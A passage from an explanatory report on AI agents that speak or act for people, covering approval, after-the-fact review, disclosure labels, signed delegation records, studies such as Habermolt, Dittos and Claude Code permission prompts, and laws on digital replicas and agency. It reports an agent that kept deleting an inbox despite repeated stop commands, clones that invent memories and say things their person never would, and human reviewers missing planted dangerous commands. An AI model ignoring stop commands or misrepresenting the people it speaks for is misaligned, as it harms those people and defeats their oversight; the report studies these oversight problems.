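A further, exploratory analysis compared the individual versions:

| Who judged | Kind of message | Change in acceptance when an agent sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Senders | Their own news, fully identified, with little or moderate detail | Down 24 points |
| Recipients | The sender's own news, fully identified | Down 28 to 30 points |
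| Recipients | Someone else's news, fully identified | Down 13 to 15 points |
| Recipients | Someone else's news, anonymous, with moderate or high detail | Up 14 to 16 points |

The people whose news others were sharing showed no significant change for any version. They may have cared more that the message was about them than about who or what sent it.

Guo, Xu and colleagues attribute the results to privacy concerns, but some participants may have objected to impersonation. In one situation, the fully identified version of a message about the sender's own news began "Jane here", which is false when Jane's agent writes it. An objection to impersonation would help explain why recipients reacted about twice as strongly to identified messages about the sender as to those about other people. A message such as "This is Jane's assistant" would reveal her name just as clearly without impersonating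 her, so comparing reactions to the two messages would show which explanation is right.

People in the study also drew the line in very different places. Two people who judged the same situation in the same role and condition agreed on 59% of the versions on average, compared with 50% if they had answered by coin toss. One person's answers in two different situations matched 64% of the time. Guo, Xu and colleagues conclude that a fixed profile can't capture someone's limits, and that users need to inspect and revise them as circumstances change. That seems right, although a person's past answers still slightly predict their answers in new situations. A rule against naming people without asking would probably suit more users than a rule about how much detail to give.

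These were imagined messages that most people would hesitate to send at all, so the results may not apply to ordinary correspondence. Reading each draft doesn't solve the problem either. Guo, Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people with positive attitudes towards AI missed harmful leaks in an agent's drafts, or accepted them because the message was more useful.

### Asking when the AI is unsure or the stakes are high

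An assistant who asked about everything would be useless, and one who never asked would be alarming. In principle, the AI should interrupt Maria when

q × H > c,

where q is the probability that she would reject the message, H is the harm it would do and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose there is a 2% chance that she would reject a message, and an interruption costs her the equivalent of 50p. If the message is a reply about parking that could do £10 of harm, the expected harm is 20p and the AI should send it. If it is a quotation that could lose her £5,000, the expected harm is £100 and the AI should ask.

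The AI has to estimate both q and H, and it may be most confident when it has misunderstood her. Pochampally tested how well ten models decide when to ask, using 156 short scenarios about emails, files, purchases and other tasks. Three computer science students had judged whether the AI should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Depending on the model, the AI chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students thought it should ask or refuse.

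Pochampally also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. All ten models became much less likely to act when the user hadn't requested the action, and less likely when nobody could undo it. But most were about equally likely to act whether or not other people would see the result. That is worrying for an AI that speaks in someone's name, because this visibility is what made students want to confirm emails. The test used only three types of situation for each feature, so other situations might give different results.

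Every model also stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task than when it only judged the proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company that tests its agent with a questionnaire could therefore badly overestimate how often the agent will consult users. Since the models followed explicit rules well, Maria would do better to write "always ask before quoting a price" than to rely on the AI's judgment of what matters.

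The wording of the AI's question also affects whether it gets a useful answer. In Pochampally's tests, a plain "yes" settled simple requests for permission 97.5% of the time but was much less reliable for mixed questions. If the AI asks "Should I send the old quote or the new one, and can I offer a discount?", it can't tell from Maria's "yes" which quote to send.

An AI can also stay silent when it has too little information about the person. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents represent people in public discussions. In autonomous mode, an agent joins a discussion only if it judges that it has enough information about its user, and it then contributes without involving the user at the time. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews them about the topic. The interview is safer for someone whose opinion has changed, because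 an agent relying on an old record may not detect that the record is out of date.

### Checking afterwards

When conversations are too fast or too numerous to approve in advance, a person can review the messages after they are sent. The system keeps a log and shows Maria the messages she should look at. The log should include what the AI was responding to, because "Yes, that's fine" could be harmless or disastrous depending on the question. A correction should go to everyone who received the original message and identify the mistake, because "please disregard my last message" leaves a client wondering which part was wrong.

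Reviewing messages after they are sent limits how long a mistake lasts but can't prevent it. If the AI accepts a low offer on Monday, the buyer may have sold his old car by the time Maria reads the log on Tuesday. The system could instead hold each message for an hour and send it unless she objects, so she could stop it without having to approve everything. But if she is asleep or on a plane, her silence doesn't mean she agrees.

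She also needs a way to stop the AI altogether. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which an OpenClaw agent began deleting a Gmail inbox and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to her account, because the agent may not obey another instruction.

### How much checking is enough?

Some invented numbers help to compare ways of checking. Suppose Maria's AI sends N = 60 messages a day, and p = 2% of them misrepresent her, which makes 1.2 bad messages a day. When she reads a bad message, she spots the problem with probability d = 0.7. If she reads a randomly chosen share r of the messages, the number she fails to catch is

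N × p × (1 − r × d).

At 20 seconds per message, her options look like this:

| What Maria reads | Time per day | Bad messages missed per day | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 minutes | 0.36 | about 131 |
| A random tenth | 2 minutes | about 1.12 | about 407 |
| The riskiest tenth, containing half of the bad messages | 2 minutes | 0.78 | about 285 |

In the last row, she reads half of the bad messages, so she misses 1.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.78. She catches five times as many per minute as she would by reading everything or a random sample, but she misses more than twice as many as she would by reading everything.

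The result depends heavily on d, the share of bad messages Maria catches when she reads them, and its assumed value is probably too high. People caught only a third to a half of reversed answers to moral and political questions. If Maria caught the same share of bad messages, she would miss 0.6 to 0.8 a day even if she read everything. She may also read less carefully when she has more to read. If she spotted only 35% of the problems when reading all 60 messages, but 70% of those in the riskiest six when reading only those six, the two methods would catch the same number.

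The 2% error rate is an average, and Maria doesn't know what the rate is. Her AI might do well for months and then make 20 mistakes in a week because she changed her prices and forgot to tell it. She could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of messages, but this would be slow. If she checked six a day, she would find a bad one about every 12 days and might decide in the meantime that there were none.

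The risk ranking assumes that something can recognise half of the bad messages. If the AI ranks its own messages, it may rate the mistakes it is most confident about as the least risky. If she checked a few random messages along with the risky ones, she would have some chance of discovering this.

The formula also counts every misrepresentation equally, though one wrong price could matter more than a hundred cheerful greetings. It assumes that catching a misrepresentation solves the problem, which is true only if Maria reads the message before it goes out. She can read a short message in 20 seconds, but she can't also look up what she promised the client in March, so checking the important messages properly would take longer than the table shows.

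### Telling the listener

Maria can also warn her clients that she hasn't approved what they are reading. Labeling a message "AI" isn't enough, because the label applies equally to a letter she edited for an hour and a reply she has never seen. "Written by Maria's AI and not checked by her" is clumsier, but clients who read it will know to confirm anything important.

A label at the top of a message is lost when someone copies only the text below it, but the wording can still show that the person being represented didn't write the message. *From Role to Person* (2026) describes "twin agents" that represent an absent colleague but should never impersonate them or commit actions on their behalf. An agent could follow this rule by writing "Maria has usually objected to deadlines like this" instead of "I object".

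The choice of voice matters for the same reason. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) warns that listeners can still form expectations based on the identity of the person whose voice they recognise, even when they notice that the voice doesn't fit its carrier. If Maria hasn't approved a message, a plain synthetic voice would be better than a copy of hers.

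Labeling a statement as AI-generated doesn't stop people from relying on it. Judge Lang knew that an AI had produced Christopher Pelkey's statement and still believed that Pelkey had expressed forgiveness. Labels can also hurt people who need AI to communicate. Bank staff hung up on Kadeem because they mistook his speech device for an AI, and a label saying "AI" would hardly have helped him. "I'm using a device to speak, and these are my words" would be more accurate and might persuade staff to listen.

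### Signed delegation records

A signed delegation record could show a client what Maria allows her AI to agree to, whereas a label shows only that an AI is speaking. The record is a short digital document, such as "This agent may arrange and move meetings for Maria until 31 March. It may not agree prices." Tobin South and colleagues proposed a system of this kind for AI agents in 2025, building on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another.

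The record relies on a pair of mathematically linked keys. Maria keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Her software uses the private key to produce a signature for the record, and anyone can test it with the public key:

signature = Sign(private key, record)

Verify(public key, record, signature) = true or false.

If someone changes "may not agree prices" to "may agree prices", the test fails. The client's software also checks that the public key belongs to Maria, that the record hasn't expired and that she hasn't cancelled it. The agent must also prove that it holds its own secret key, identified in the record, so that an impostor can't copy the record and pose as her agent.

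A client offered 20% off can then see that the agent had no permission to make the offer. He would know not to rely on it, which might spare Maria a dispute. If platforms required such records, they would also help against impersonation. Whoever used June Chong's photographs on MoltMatch couldn't have produced a record with her signature.

The record shows what Maria authorised, but not whether she would endorse a particular message. An agent authorised to arrange meetings could tell a client that she can't wait to see him, and the message would pass every check. The record also doesn't help a client who never looks at it, so his email program would have to run the checks and show him the result in plain language.

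Some limits would be unwise to show. If Maria's agent is buying a car and its record gives a maximum of £8,000, the seller will ask for £8,000. She could leave the amount out of the record and have her own software enforce it, but then the seller would have to take the agent's offer on trust.

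## Do people use the approval they are given?

A log, an edit button and a weekly reminder protect Maria only if she uses them. Few organisations have published records of how people use such controls when an AI speaks for them. In the available evidence, some people hardly checked, and others checked so closely that delegating saved them no effort.

### Agents that debate in public

One of the most detailed records comes from Habermolt, the website where AI agents join public debates for their users. When the paper *Habermolt* appeared in May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations.

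An agent learns about its user by chatting with them and saves what it learns to a text document called its memory. At intervals the user sets, it decides on its own which deliberations to join. In each one, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a shared position. It can also propose its own. A voting rule called the Schulze method then uses everyone's rankings to compare the statements in pairs and pick a winner.

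Deliberations have no fixed end, so the winner can change at any time. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site inserts it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents move it. Until then, the site may count a user as ranking a statement that neither the user nor their agent has considered.

Users don't approve any of this in advance, and may not know which debates their agent has joined. Afterwards they can edit or withdraw an opinion, or ask the agent to rewrite it, and the site recalculates the result. Once a week, the site emails each user the recent unreviewed action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them, with a link to the page where they can change it. This is close to the riskiest-first review that looked most efficient in the arithmetic for Maria. But the model compares each action with the agent's memory of the user, so it can't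 detect a mistake in that memory.

### Do the opinions all sound alike?

The researchers suspected that agents working alone might fall back on generic views, so they measured the cosine similarity between pairs of opinions in each deliberation. The average was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote alone and 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with "Technical safety governance is".

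Almost all of those agents had what the researchers call a substantial memory of their user, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about 35 words, and few people could explain their politics in that space. Longer memories didn't seem to help. Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions (the correlation between memory length and similarity to the other agents' opinions was +0.15). Agents that users ran on their own software, presumably with a wider range of models, averaged 0.747.

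These results suggest that the models' default views are replacing the users' own, but similarity is only an indirect sign of misrepresentation. If the site attached every opinion in a deliberation to the wrong user, many users would be misrepresented, but the average similarity would stay the same. Similar opinions can also be accurate, since 50 people who join a website about AI deliberation may well agree about AI governance. The score also depends on vocabulary, so two opinions can be rated as similar even if one supports a proposal and the other opposes it.

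The comparison with interviews has weaknesses too. It compares 33 opinions with 766, and the interviewed users had picked the topic, so they probably cared about it and had more distinctive things to say. The researchers argue that differences between users can't explain the gap on their own, but those differences could explain a good part of it. A better test would be to interview users on topics their agents had already written opinions on, then ask them which version they accept.

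Nobody asked users about the winning statements either. Instead, two language models used each agent's memory and opinion to judge whether the site's winning statement represented the user better than one that a single AI had written from all the opinions. One model chose the winning statement in 62% of its clear verdicts, and the other in 93%. This shows that the voting works reasonably well if the opinions are right. But if the agents have all drifted towards the same generic view, a statement of that view would also score well.

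### Eight users out of 91

*Habermolt* reports that only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site had ever revised one. It also reports that 82% of opinions were never revised. Eight people seem unlikely to account for the other 18%, but agents can also update opinions on their own, which may explain the difference.

In the few corrections they made, users often toned down claims that were too strong. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another changed "always" to "generally" and added an exception for national security. Others wanted the agent to mention a second position they also held. One user objected to the style, writing "I don't even know what this is saying".

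The site's instructions may cause some of the overstatement. They tell agents to open with a clear claim, avoid words such as "however" and never present both sides. An agent can therefore leave out its user's mixed feelings even when it has evidence of them. The instructions let it write that it has no clear position, but a person with mixed feelings may have a definite position that takes two sentences to state.

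Asking the agent to fix an opinion didn't always work. Of 12 exchanges where users explained what was wrong, nine ended with a saved revision and three with the user giving up. One user cited the failure of Soviet central planning, and the agent added the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government. In two of the nine saved revisions, users had inserted whole sentences by hand.

Even a successful correction doesn't change the agent's earlier statements. It usually updates the agent's memory, so later opinions should improve, but the user has to find and fix each old one. The 159 agents have 2,404 opinions, an average of about 15 each. The site also can't distinguish revisions that fix an agent's mistake from those that reflect a change of mind. This matters because users who have changed their minds may want to keep the old statements as an accurate record of what they used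 to think.

### Satisfied, or not looking?

The other 83 users may have been happy with their opinions, or they may never have read them. The revision rate can't separate these explanations, because it combines three things:

share who revise = share who look × share of those who find a mistake × share of those who fix it.

Two sets of invented numbers give the same result:

| | Mostly satisfied | Mostly inattentive |
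|---|---|---|
| Users who looked at their agent's opinions | 90% | 12% |
| Of those, found one they rejected | 12% | 90% |
| Of those, corrected it | 80% | 80% |
| Users who revised an opinion | about 8 of 91 | about 8 of 91 |
| Users with an opinion they would reject | about 11 | about 82 |

The last row assumes that the people who looked are typical of everyone else. In the first case the site works well, and in the second it has spoken for nine out of ten users in words they would reject.

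There is some evidence that users were satisfied. Over 22 days, 13 users approved, edited or asked for a rewrite of something their agent had done. Only eight users had ever revised an opinion, so several of the 13 had probably looked at their agent's work and been content with it. But the site was designed so that people could ignore it, and the experiments on choice blindness suggest that even those who looked would have missed some mistakes. Inattention therefore seems the better explanation for most of the 83, though that doesn't mean most of them would object to what they haven't read.

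Some users may also have noticed a mistake but not cared enough to correct it. The example interview in *Habermolt* is about bananas and blueberries, and few people would log in to fix a misstated opinion on that topic.

Records of who opened the emails and the revision pages would show how many people looked. To find out how many would object, the researchers could pick opinions at random and ask the users they were attributed to whether they agree, instead of waiting for complaints. They could also show each user, on a private page, some of their agent's real opinions along with one that the researchers had reversed. Users who rejected the reversed opinion and accepted the others would probably be satisfied with their agent's opinions, while users who accepted all of them would not be reading carefully.

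### After fifty prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests, because most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them.

A test with planted errors gives much better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If Maria caught bad messages at the average rate, she would still let through about one bad message a day after reading all 60.

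Many users had already turned off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of the tool's command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without one, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, an automatic check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The check caught 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer at work, but they would have needed to be far more careful to turn 13.6% into a good result.

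An automatic check is harder to build for speech than for actions. Deleting a company's database is dangerous whoever does it, but "I'd be happy to work late" misrepresents Maria only if she wouldn't be. Habermolt's risk score attempts such a check, using only the agent's memory.

People do seem to use their judgment when the question is worth answering. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are surely requests for small changes, but they still show that people are reading. Habermolt suggests prompting users more often, but this could produce more approvals without thought. Maria may do better to settle a few important points with her AI than to approve 60 messages.

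Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who keeps prior approval for what others will read. He doesn't want to "click approve all the time" when coding, so he lets the automatic check handle it. But when Claude Code reviews another team's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review himself. This is an anecdote about one person from a company's promotional page, though his habit matches that of the students who let an agent search their files freely but wanted to confirm its emails.

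### Listening in on a call

People watched their AI much more closely when it spoke aloud in a live conversation. Cheng, Shirado and Kasahara (2025), in *Conversational Agents on Your Behalf*, tested 18 pairs of people in voice calls. One person in each pair, the user, had to ask their partner about fictional students while secretly doing sums. Both would earn a bonus if the user solved 70 sums in five minutes.

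The user had an agent's help in two of the three calls and no help in the other. The agent played clips of the user's voice, which the researchers had recorded in an eight-minute practice conversation, and a language model chose the clip that best fitted what the partner had just said. With full automation, the user couldn't hear the call or join in. With shared control, the user heard everything, saw a transcript and could cut in by speaking.

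Compared with full automation, users solved 33% fewer sums without help and 36% fewer with shared control, even though under shared control the agent supplied about 40% of the words on their side. They used the time it saved to listen to it. Thirteen of the 18 users said shared control made taking part more of an effort, and nine felt they had to keep monitoring the agent even when its replies were fine. Users interrupted it only about once every two calls.

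The users seem to have been cautious because they cared about how they came across, even though nobody would judge them on what they said about an imaginary student. With full automation they could concentrate on the sums, but some said they felt "in the dark". The users rated that conversation worse than the ones they had joined, while their partners rated all three about equally.

Only three partners suspected that anything was automated, although eight of the pairs talked almost every day. Two of the three already knew about the team's research, and the third heard the agent repeat irrelevant replies because of a fault. After the researchers explained the experiment, partners tried to identify which call was which. They correctly identified the call without an agent eight times out of 18, the fully automated call ten times and the call with shared control five times. Guessing would identify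 each type about six times.

Partners had noticed odd replies during the calls but explained them away. When the agent repeated a question, some assumed their answer had been unclear and answered again. One partner kept referring to a student as "they" and heard "he" back, but realised only afterwards what had probably happened. So someone who can't listen in can't count on the other person to report a mistake, because the other person may not recognise it as one.

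Each clip was something the user had really said, but that didn't guarantee it would fit the conversation. "Can you elaborate?" is a reasonable response to a vague answer, but it sounds obtuse after a simple sentence, which is when one partner heard it.

All the users were new to the system, and Cheng and colleagues think users might monitor it less once they trust it. Judging by the testers who stopped noticing dangerous commands, people can also become less vigilant without good reason to trust the system. Cheng and colleagues propose letting users preview and queue replies, or set the aim of the conversation and leave the wording to the agent. They didn't test either idea, and previewing replies might take as much attention as listening.

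### Clones that report back

Maria can't listen in on a meeting she has skipped, so she depends on what she hears about it later. A group at Microsoft has spent several years building agents called Dittos, which look and sound like a particular person and take part in meetings for them. For *Dittos* (2024), Leong, Tang and colleagues held focus groups with 24 people, then staged meetings with ten teams (39 people) at a large technology company. Researchers worked behind the scenes to make the agents seem automatic. Each team met both a Ditto of the absent colleague and a "Delegate", an agent that didn't resemble that colleague.

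The Dittos showed more promise for creating a sense of presence and trust. Cutrell, Tang and colleagues (2026) returned to this finding in a position paper also called *Dittos*, noting that coworkers may trust a Ditto more than a generic assistant even when the same AI produces both. They conclude that a Ditto may be more persuasive than the underlying AI warrants. A Ditto with access to the person's notes could deserve some extra trust, but a familiar voice doesn't make an invented answer more likely to be true.

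The group that built Dittos says invented answers are a real problem. They have seen Dittos confidently say things the person never would, make up memories, act as a confidant and derail meetings. They give no numbers, so it's unclear how often this happened, but they had little reason to exaggerate their own system's faults.

Because the person is absent, the group proposes that a Ditto report back on every conversation. They admit that this works only partly. Watching full recordings is often impractical, and AI summaries can leave out facial expressions and tone of voice. If the Ditto made up a shared memory, the summary might include it as an ordinary remark, and Maria would have to recognise it as false. In *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent*, the absent person watches the recorded meeting and responds to it, which avoids some of these problems but means that skipping the meeting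 saves little time.

A Ditto's other safeguard could be a label, but Cutrell and colleagues doubt that disclosure can solve the problem. They argue that if a Ditto works because people forget what it is, requiring it to remind them would defeat its purpose, though they add that they are not calling for deception. Their argument seems to count more against the Ditto than against the label. If coworkers stop trusting a Ditto's answers as soon as they remember what it is, they probably had no good reason to trust those answers before.

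Some of what such agents do works well even when it is labelled. DigitalMe, an AI twin that Microsoft's own staff use in Teams and Outlook, puts a label at the start of each message it sends. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) reports that it handled 158 questions in one 60-minute session and answered about 90% of them satisfactorily, though the company doesn't explain who judged this. At an average of one question every 23 seconds, the presenter could hardly have approved each answer while also running the session. About 16 of the answers were also unsatisfactory, by the same figures. DigitalMe can flag questions that its sources don't cover, but this doesn't catch answers that are confident and wrong.

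In the Microsoft group's latest trial, student interns talked to Dittos of two senior mentors. The mentors often used topics from those conversations to start their own with the interns. One mentor noticed that several interns were asking similar questions, and wrote a long list of answers for his Ditto to use. He read the reports because they were useful to him, not because someone had asked him to look for errors. Talking to the interns also let the mentors hear about mistakes that weren't in any summary, if an intern thought to mention that the Ditto had said something odd.

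## What does the law let a person refuse, and when do the AI's words bind them?

Maria might ask a lawyer to stop an AI that somebody built to talk like her, or to get her out of something her own AI agreed to. The law can help her a good deal in stopping the imitation if it copies her face or voice, but much less if it only copies how she writes. To decide whether her own AI's agreement binds her, lawyers mostly have to reason from rules that predate language models.

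### Likeness, data and invented words

Most US states recognise a right of publicity. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview from the law firm Wiley, describes it as protection against unauthorised commercial use of someone's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. A company that sold sessions with a fake Alisa Cohn would probably infringe this right, but a colleague who built a fake Maria to amuse the office probably wouldn't, because he isn't selling anything.

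Data protection law covers both the material that goes into a clone and what the clone produces. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union and, in a British version, in the UK, Maria's emails are personal data, and so is a false statement about her. She can ask a company what data it holds about her, have errors corrected and sometimes demand deletion. But the company doesn't always need her consent to use her data, since the GDPR allows other grounds, such as a legitimate interest that her own interests don't override. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health and political opinions, which almost any archive of private messages contains. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead or cover what people do at home for purely private purposes.

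German constitutional law has the clearest rule against attributing to people things they never said. In 1961 a magazine published an invented interview with Soraya Esfandiary-Bakhtiary, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, about her private life. The courts awarded her 15,000 marks, and in 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the award, reasoning that such an interview adds nothing to public debate that could outweigh her privacy.

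The politician Erhard Eppler brought a harder case in 1980, because the words he objected to had nothing to do with his private life. The rival Christian Democrats had circulated a model speech claiming he had said he wanted to test how much strain the economy could bear. The court held that a person's general right of personality also protects against invented statements of this kind, if they interfere with how the person has chosen to present themselves. Whether they do depends largely on the person's own idea of who they are. Eppler still lost, because he hadn't convinced the lower courts that the statement was invented.

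On the same day, the court ruled for the novelist Heinrich Böll, whom a television commentator had misquoted. The court said that a critic who gives his own interpretation of an ambiguous remark must make clear that it is an interpretation.

These decisions fit AI representatives well because they apply to text as much as to a cloned voice, and the words don't have to be insulting. If an AI said that Maria loves late nights at work, nobody would think worse of her, but she could say that the claim misrepresents the person she has chosen to be. An AI that writes "Maria has usually objected to deadlines like this" roughly meets the standard that the Böll decision sets for critics. Like Eppler, Maria might have trouble proving that she never said something, though a log would help. She would have a weak case against a company whose clone she had set up herself and told to speak freely.

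American law offers her less. Defamation requires damage to her reputation. The related claim of "false light", which some states recognise, requires wide publicity and a portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A friendly falsehood told to one client is neither defamation nor false light. Copyright protects the wording of her emails but not her way of writing.

### American laws on digital replicas

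American legislators have mostly concentrated on digital replicas, meaning realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance.

California's AB 2602, which became *Labor Code section 927*, deals with contracts for personal or professional services. It makes a clause unenforceable if three things are true at once:

- The clause lets a replica do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
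- It doesn't describe the intended uses in a reasonably specific way.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires.

According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee document, the person's lawyer must have negotiated the licence for the replica, and the signed contract must state the commercial terms clearly. A union can represent the person instead if its collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

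Because all three conditions have to hold, an actor with a lawyer can still sign away her voice in vague terms. Even if she has no lawyer, a vague clause can remain enforceable if the use fits the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that the bill's author gave, as an example of what he wanted to stop, a clause in which a "Player" consents to the use of their voice, "actual or simulated". The law applies to new performances from January 1, 2025, even under older contracts. New York's similar law covers only contracts signed or changed from that date on.

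Office workers, like actors, could use AB 2602. But the law wouldn't apply if a Californian company followed the Shandong firm's example and made a text-only clone of a departing human resources specialist, because the company would have copied neither her voice nor her likeness.

A companion law, AB 1836, extends California's protection of the dead, as Perkins Coie noted when it passed. Anyone who uses a replica of a dead person in a film or recording without the rights holder's permission owes at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire. The protection lasts 70 years, but only for people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at the time of their death or because of it. The law wouldn't cover the widow's chatbot of her husband, because he wasn't famous and the chatbot isn't a film or recording.

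Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives people a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. The right covers simulated voices and passes to the person's heirs. A text bot sold as "Ask Maria" might infringe it by using Maria's name to sell a service, but a bot under another name could repeat her opinions in her style without infringing it.

Congress is considering the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced in May, the bill would give every individual a national right to decide who may use their voice or visual likeness in a replica. Living people could license this right but not sell it. Unless a collective agreement governed the licence, it would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and it would last ten years at most. For a minor, the limit would be five years, and a court would have to approve the licence. Replicas already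 made under a licence could stay in circulation after it expired. The licensing rules don't let people cancel early because they changed their minds.

After a death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years in all, as long as they kept using the voice or likeness publicly. Unlike AB 1836, the bill would protect people whose voice or likeness has no commercial value, but it would give control to their heirs. The husband who hated sentimentality would presumably leave the right to his widow, who could authorise a talking version of him that he would have loathed. He could avoid this by leaving the right to someone else in his will. The bill would hardly have helped Christopher Pelkey either, if his heirs were happy with the video.

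The bill covers only "highly realistic" imitations in recordings, images and transmissions. If someone made Lennybot without Rachitsky's permission, the bill would probably cover its voice but not its typed answers. It apparently wouldn't cover June Chong's dating profile either, because whoever made the profile used existing photographs of her instead of generating them.

Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on June 18. The committee replaced the original text with a revised version, so some of these details may have changed. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that on September 30 Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt by fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn to pass the bill. It remains a proposal. If passed, it would override future state laws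 on replicas but not the ELVIS Act.

### Disclosure in the EU, and a British bill on digital twins

The EU's AI Act deals with AI representatives mainly by requiring disclosure, which doesn't let anyone refuse to be imitated. Under rules that apply from August 2026, companies that supply chatbots must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must say so, but the Act defines deepfakes as only images, audio and video.

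AI-written text needs a label if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This is one of the few places where the law rewards prior approval. The law doesn't specify how careful the review has to be, which is awkward because people rarely edit AI drafts of their own opinions.

A bill in the British Parliament goes much further. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, introduced it on September 9, 2026. She is mainly targeting the models that platforms build from people's purchases, likes and viewing habits, often without their knowledge. These models may never be used to speak in anyone's name, but her provisional definition of a digital twin would also cover AI clones, including those that only type. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*,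 she defines a twin as a digital representation of an individual, created to simulate "human appearance and/or cognitive performance", with characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences.

The bill would ban making a twin of a person without their explicit consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The British GDPR already uses this standard for sensitive data. The main change is that companies could no longer rely on their legitimate interests instead of consent. Children under 13 couldn't consent. Onwurah plans exemptions for purposes such as educational research, and for twins of the dead, so the widow wouldn't need anyone's permission.

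The bill's scope depends on which description one reads. According to Chi Onwurah MP's press release (2026), the definition covers any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. The official title, in UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), refers to software that uses personal data for "modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person". On either wording, a film recommendation service might count as a twin. So might a note in Maria's AI that one client hates phone calls, and she would then need the client's explicit consent to keep it. The provisional definition is better because it requires simulating a person's thinking, which a list of dislikes doesn't do.

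The bill is unlikely to become law without government support, according to *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* (Howse, 2026). Parliament had scheduled its second reading, the first debate on its principles, for November 13, but *What's on* (UK Parliament, 2026) did not include it among the 22 bills listed for a second reading that day.

Onwurah cites Denmark as a model. Its government proposed in 2025 to let people stop others from publishing realistic imitations of their appearance or voice, and planned for this to take effect on March 31, 2026. Her briefing treats the proposal as law and says it gives citizens "full ownership rights" over their face, voice and body, which overstates a right to object to imitations.

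### Why text has less protection

Most of the newer rules leave out an AI that imitates a person only in writing.

| Rule | Does it cover imitating someone's views in text? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German right of personality | Yes, if the text attributes invented statements to them | In force |
| GDPR | Yes, for living people, as a use of their data | In force |
| California's AB 2602 and AB 1836 | No | In force since January 2025 |
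| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Only through commercial use of their name | In force since July 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act | No | Bill, blocked in the Senate in September |
| Danish likeness law | No | Planned for March 2026; law, according to Onwurah |
| EU AI Act | Only through duties to disclose | These duties date from August 2026 |
| UK Digital Twins Bill | Yes | Bill, not yet law |

Lawmakers have decent reasons to treat text differently. Listeners can usually recognise a voice, but many people write alike, and a ban on writing like someone else would also restrict parodists and ghostwriters. A law could avoid this by applying only to text presented as Maria's, whatever its style. The German court took roughly this approach in Eppler's case, and it seems a better model for text than extending the replica laws to cover style.

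A different proposal, published by Tech Policy Press and called "data dominion", would give people ownership of any AI replica a company makes of them, on the grounds that the replica is an extension of the person. They could then exclude others, authorise uses and share in the profits. One of the proposal's two authors co-founded a company that sells personal data technology, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Ownership would help an employee whose firm wanted to keep her clone. It is less clear who would own a clone built from Maria's correspondence with her brother, since half of the messages are his. And if a person's clone is an extension of her, clients could fairly argue that its promises are hers too.

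### An agent accepts a low price

Suppose Nora, who lives in Ohio, tells an AI agent to sell her car for at least $8,000. On Monday it accepts $6,500 from a buyer, Sam. Nora says nothing to anyone for a week. The law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another, offers three ways to hold her to the sale. They are easier to follow if we first imagine that a friend, Leo, made the deal instead of the AI.

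Leo has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what Nora has said or done, that she wants him to make this deal. He knows about the $8,000, so he doesn't have that authority. If she had later texted him "just get rid of it by Friday", he might have it.

Apparent authority depends on what Sam could reasonably believe because of something Nora did. If her advertisement said "Talk to Leo about the price", Sam can rely on Leo's answer even if Nora had set a limit that Sam never heard about. Leo can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. Sam also couldn't rely on a price of $65, because a reasonable person would check whether Nora had agreed to it.

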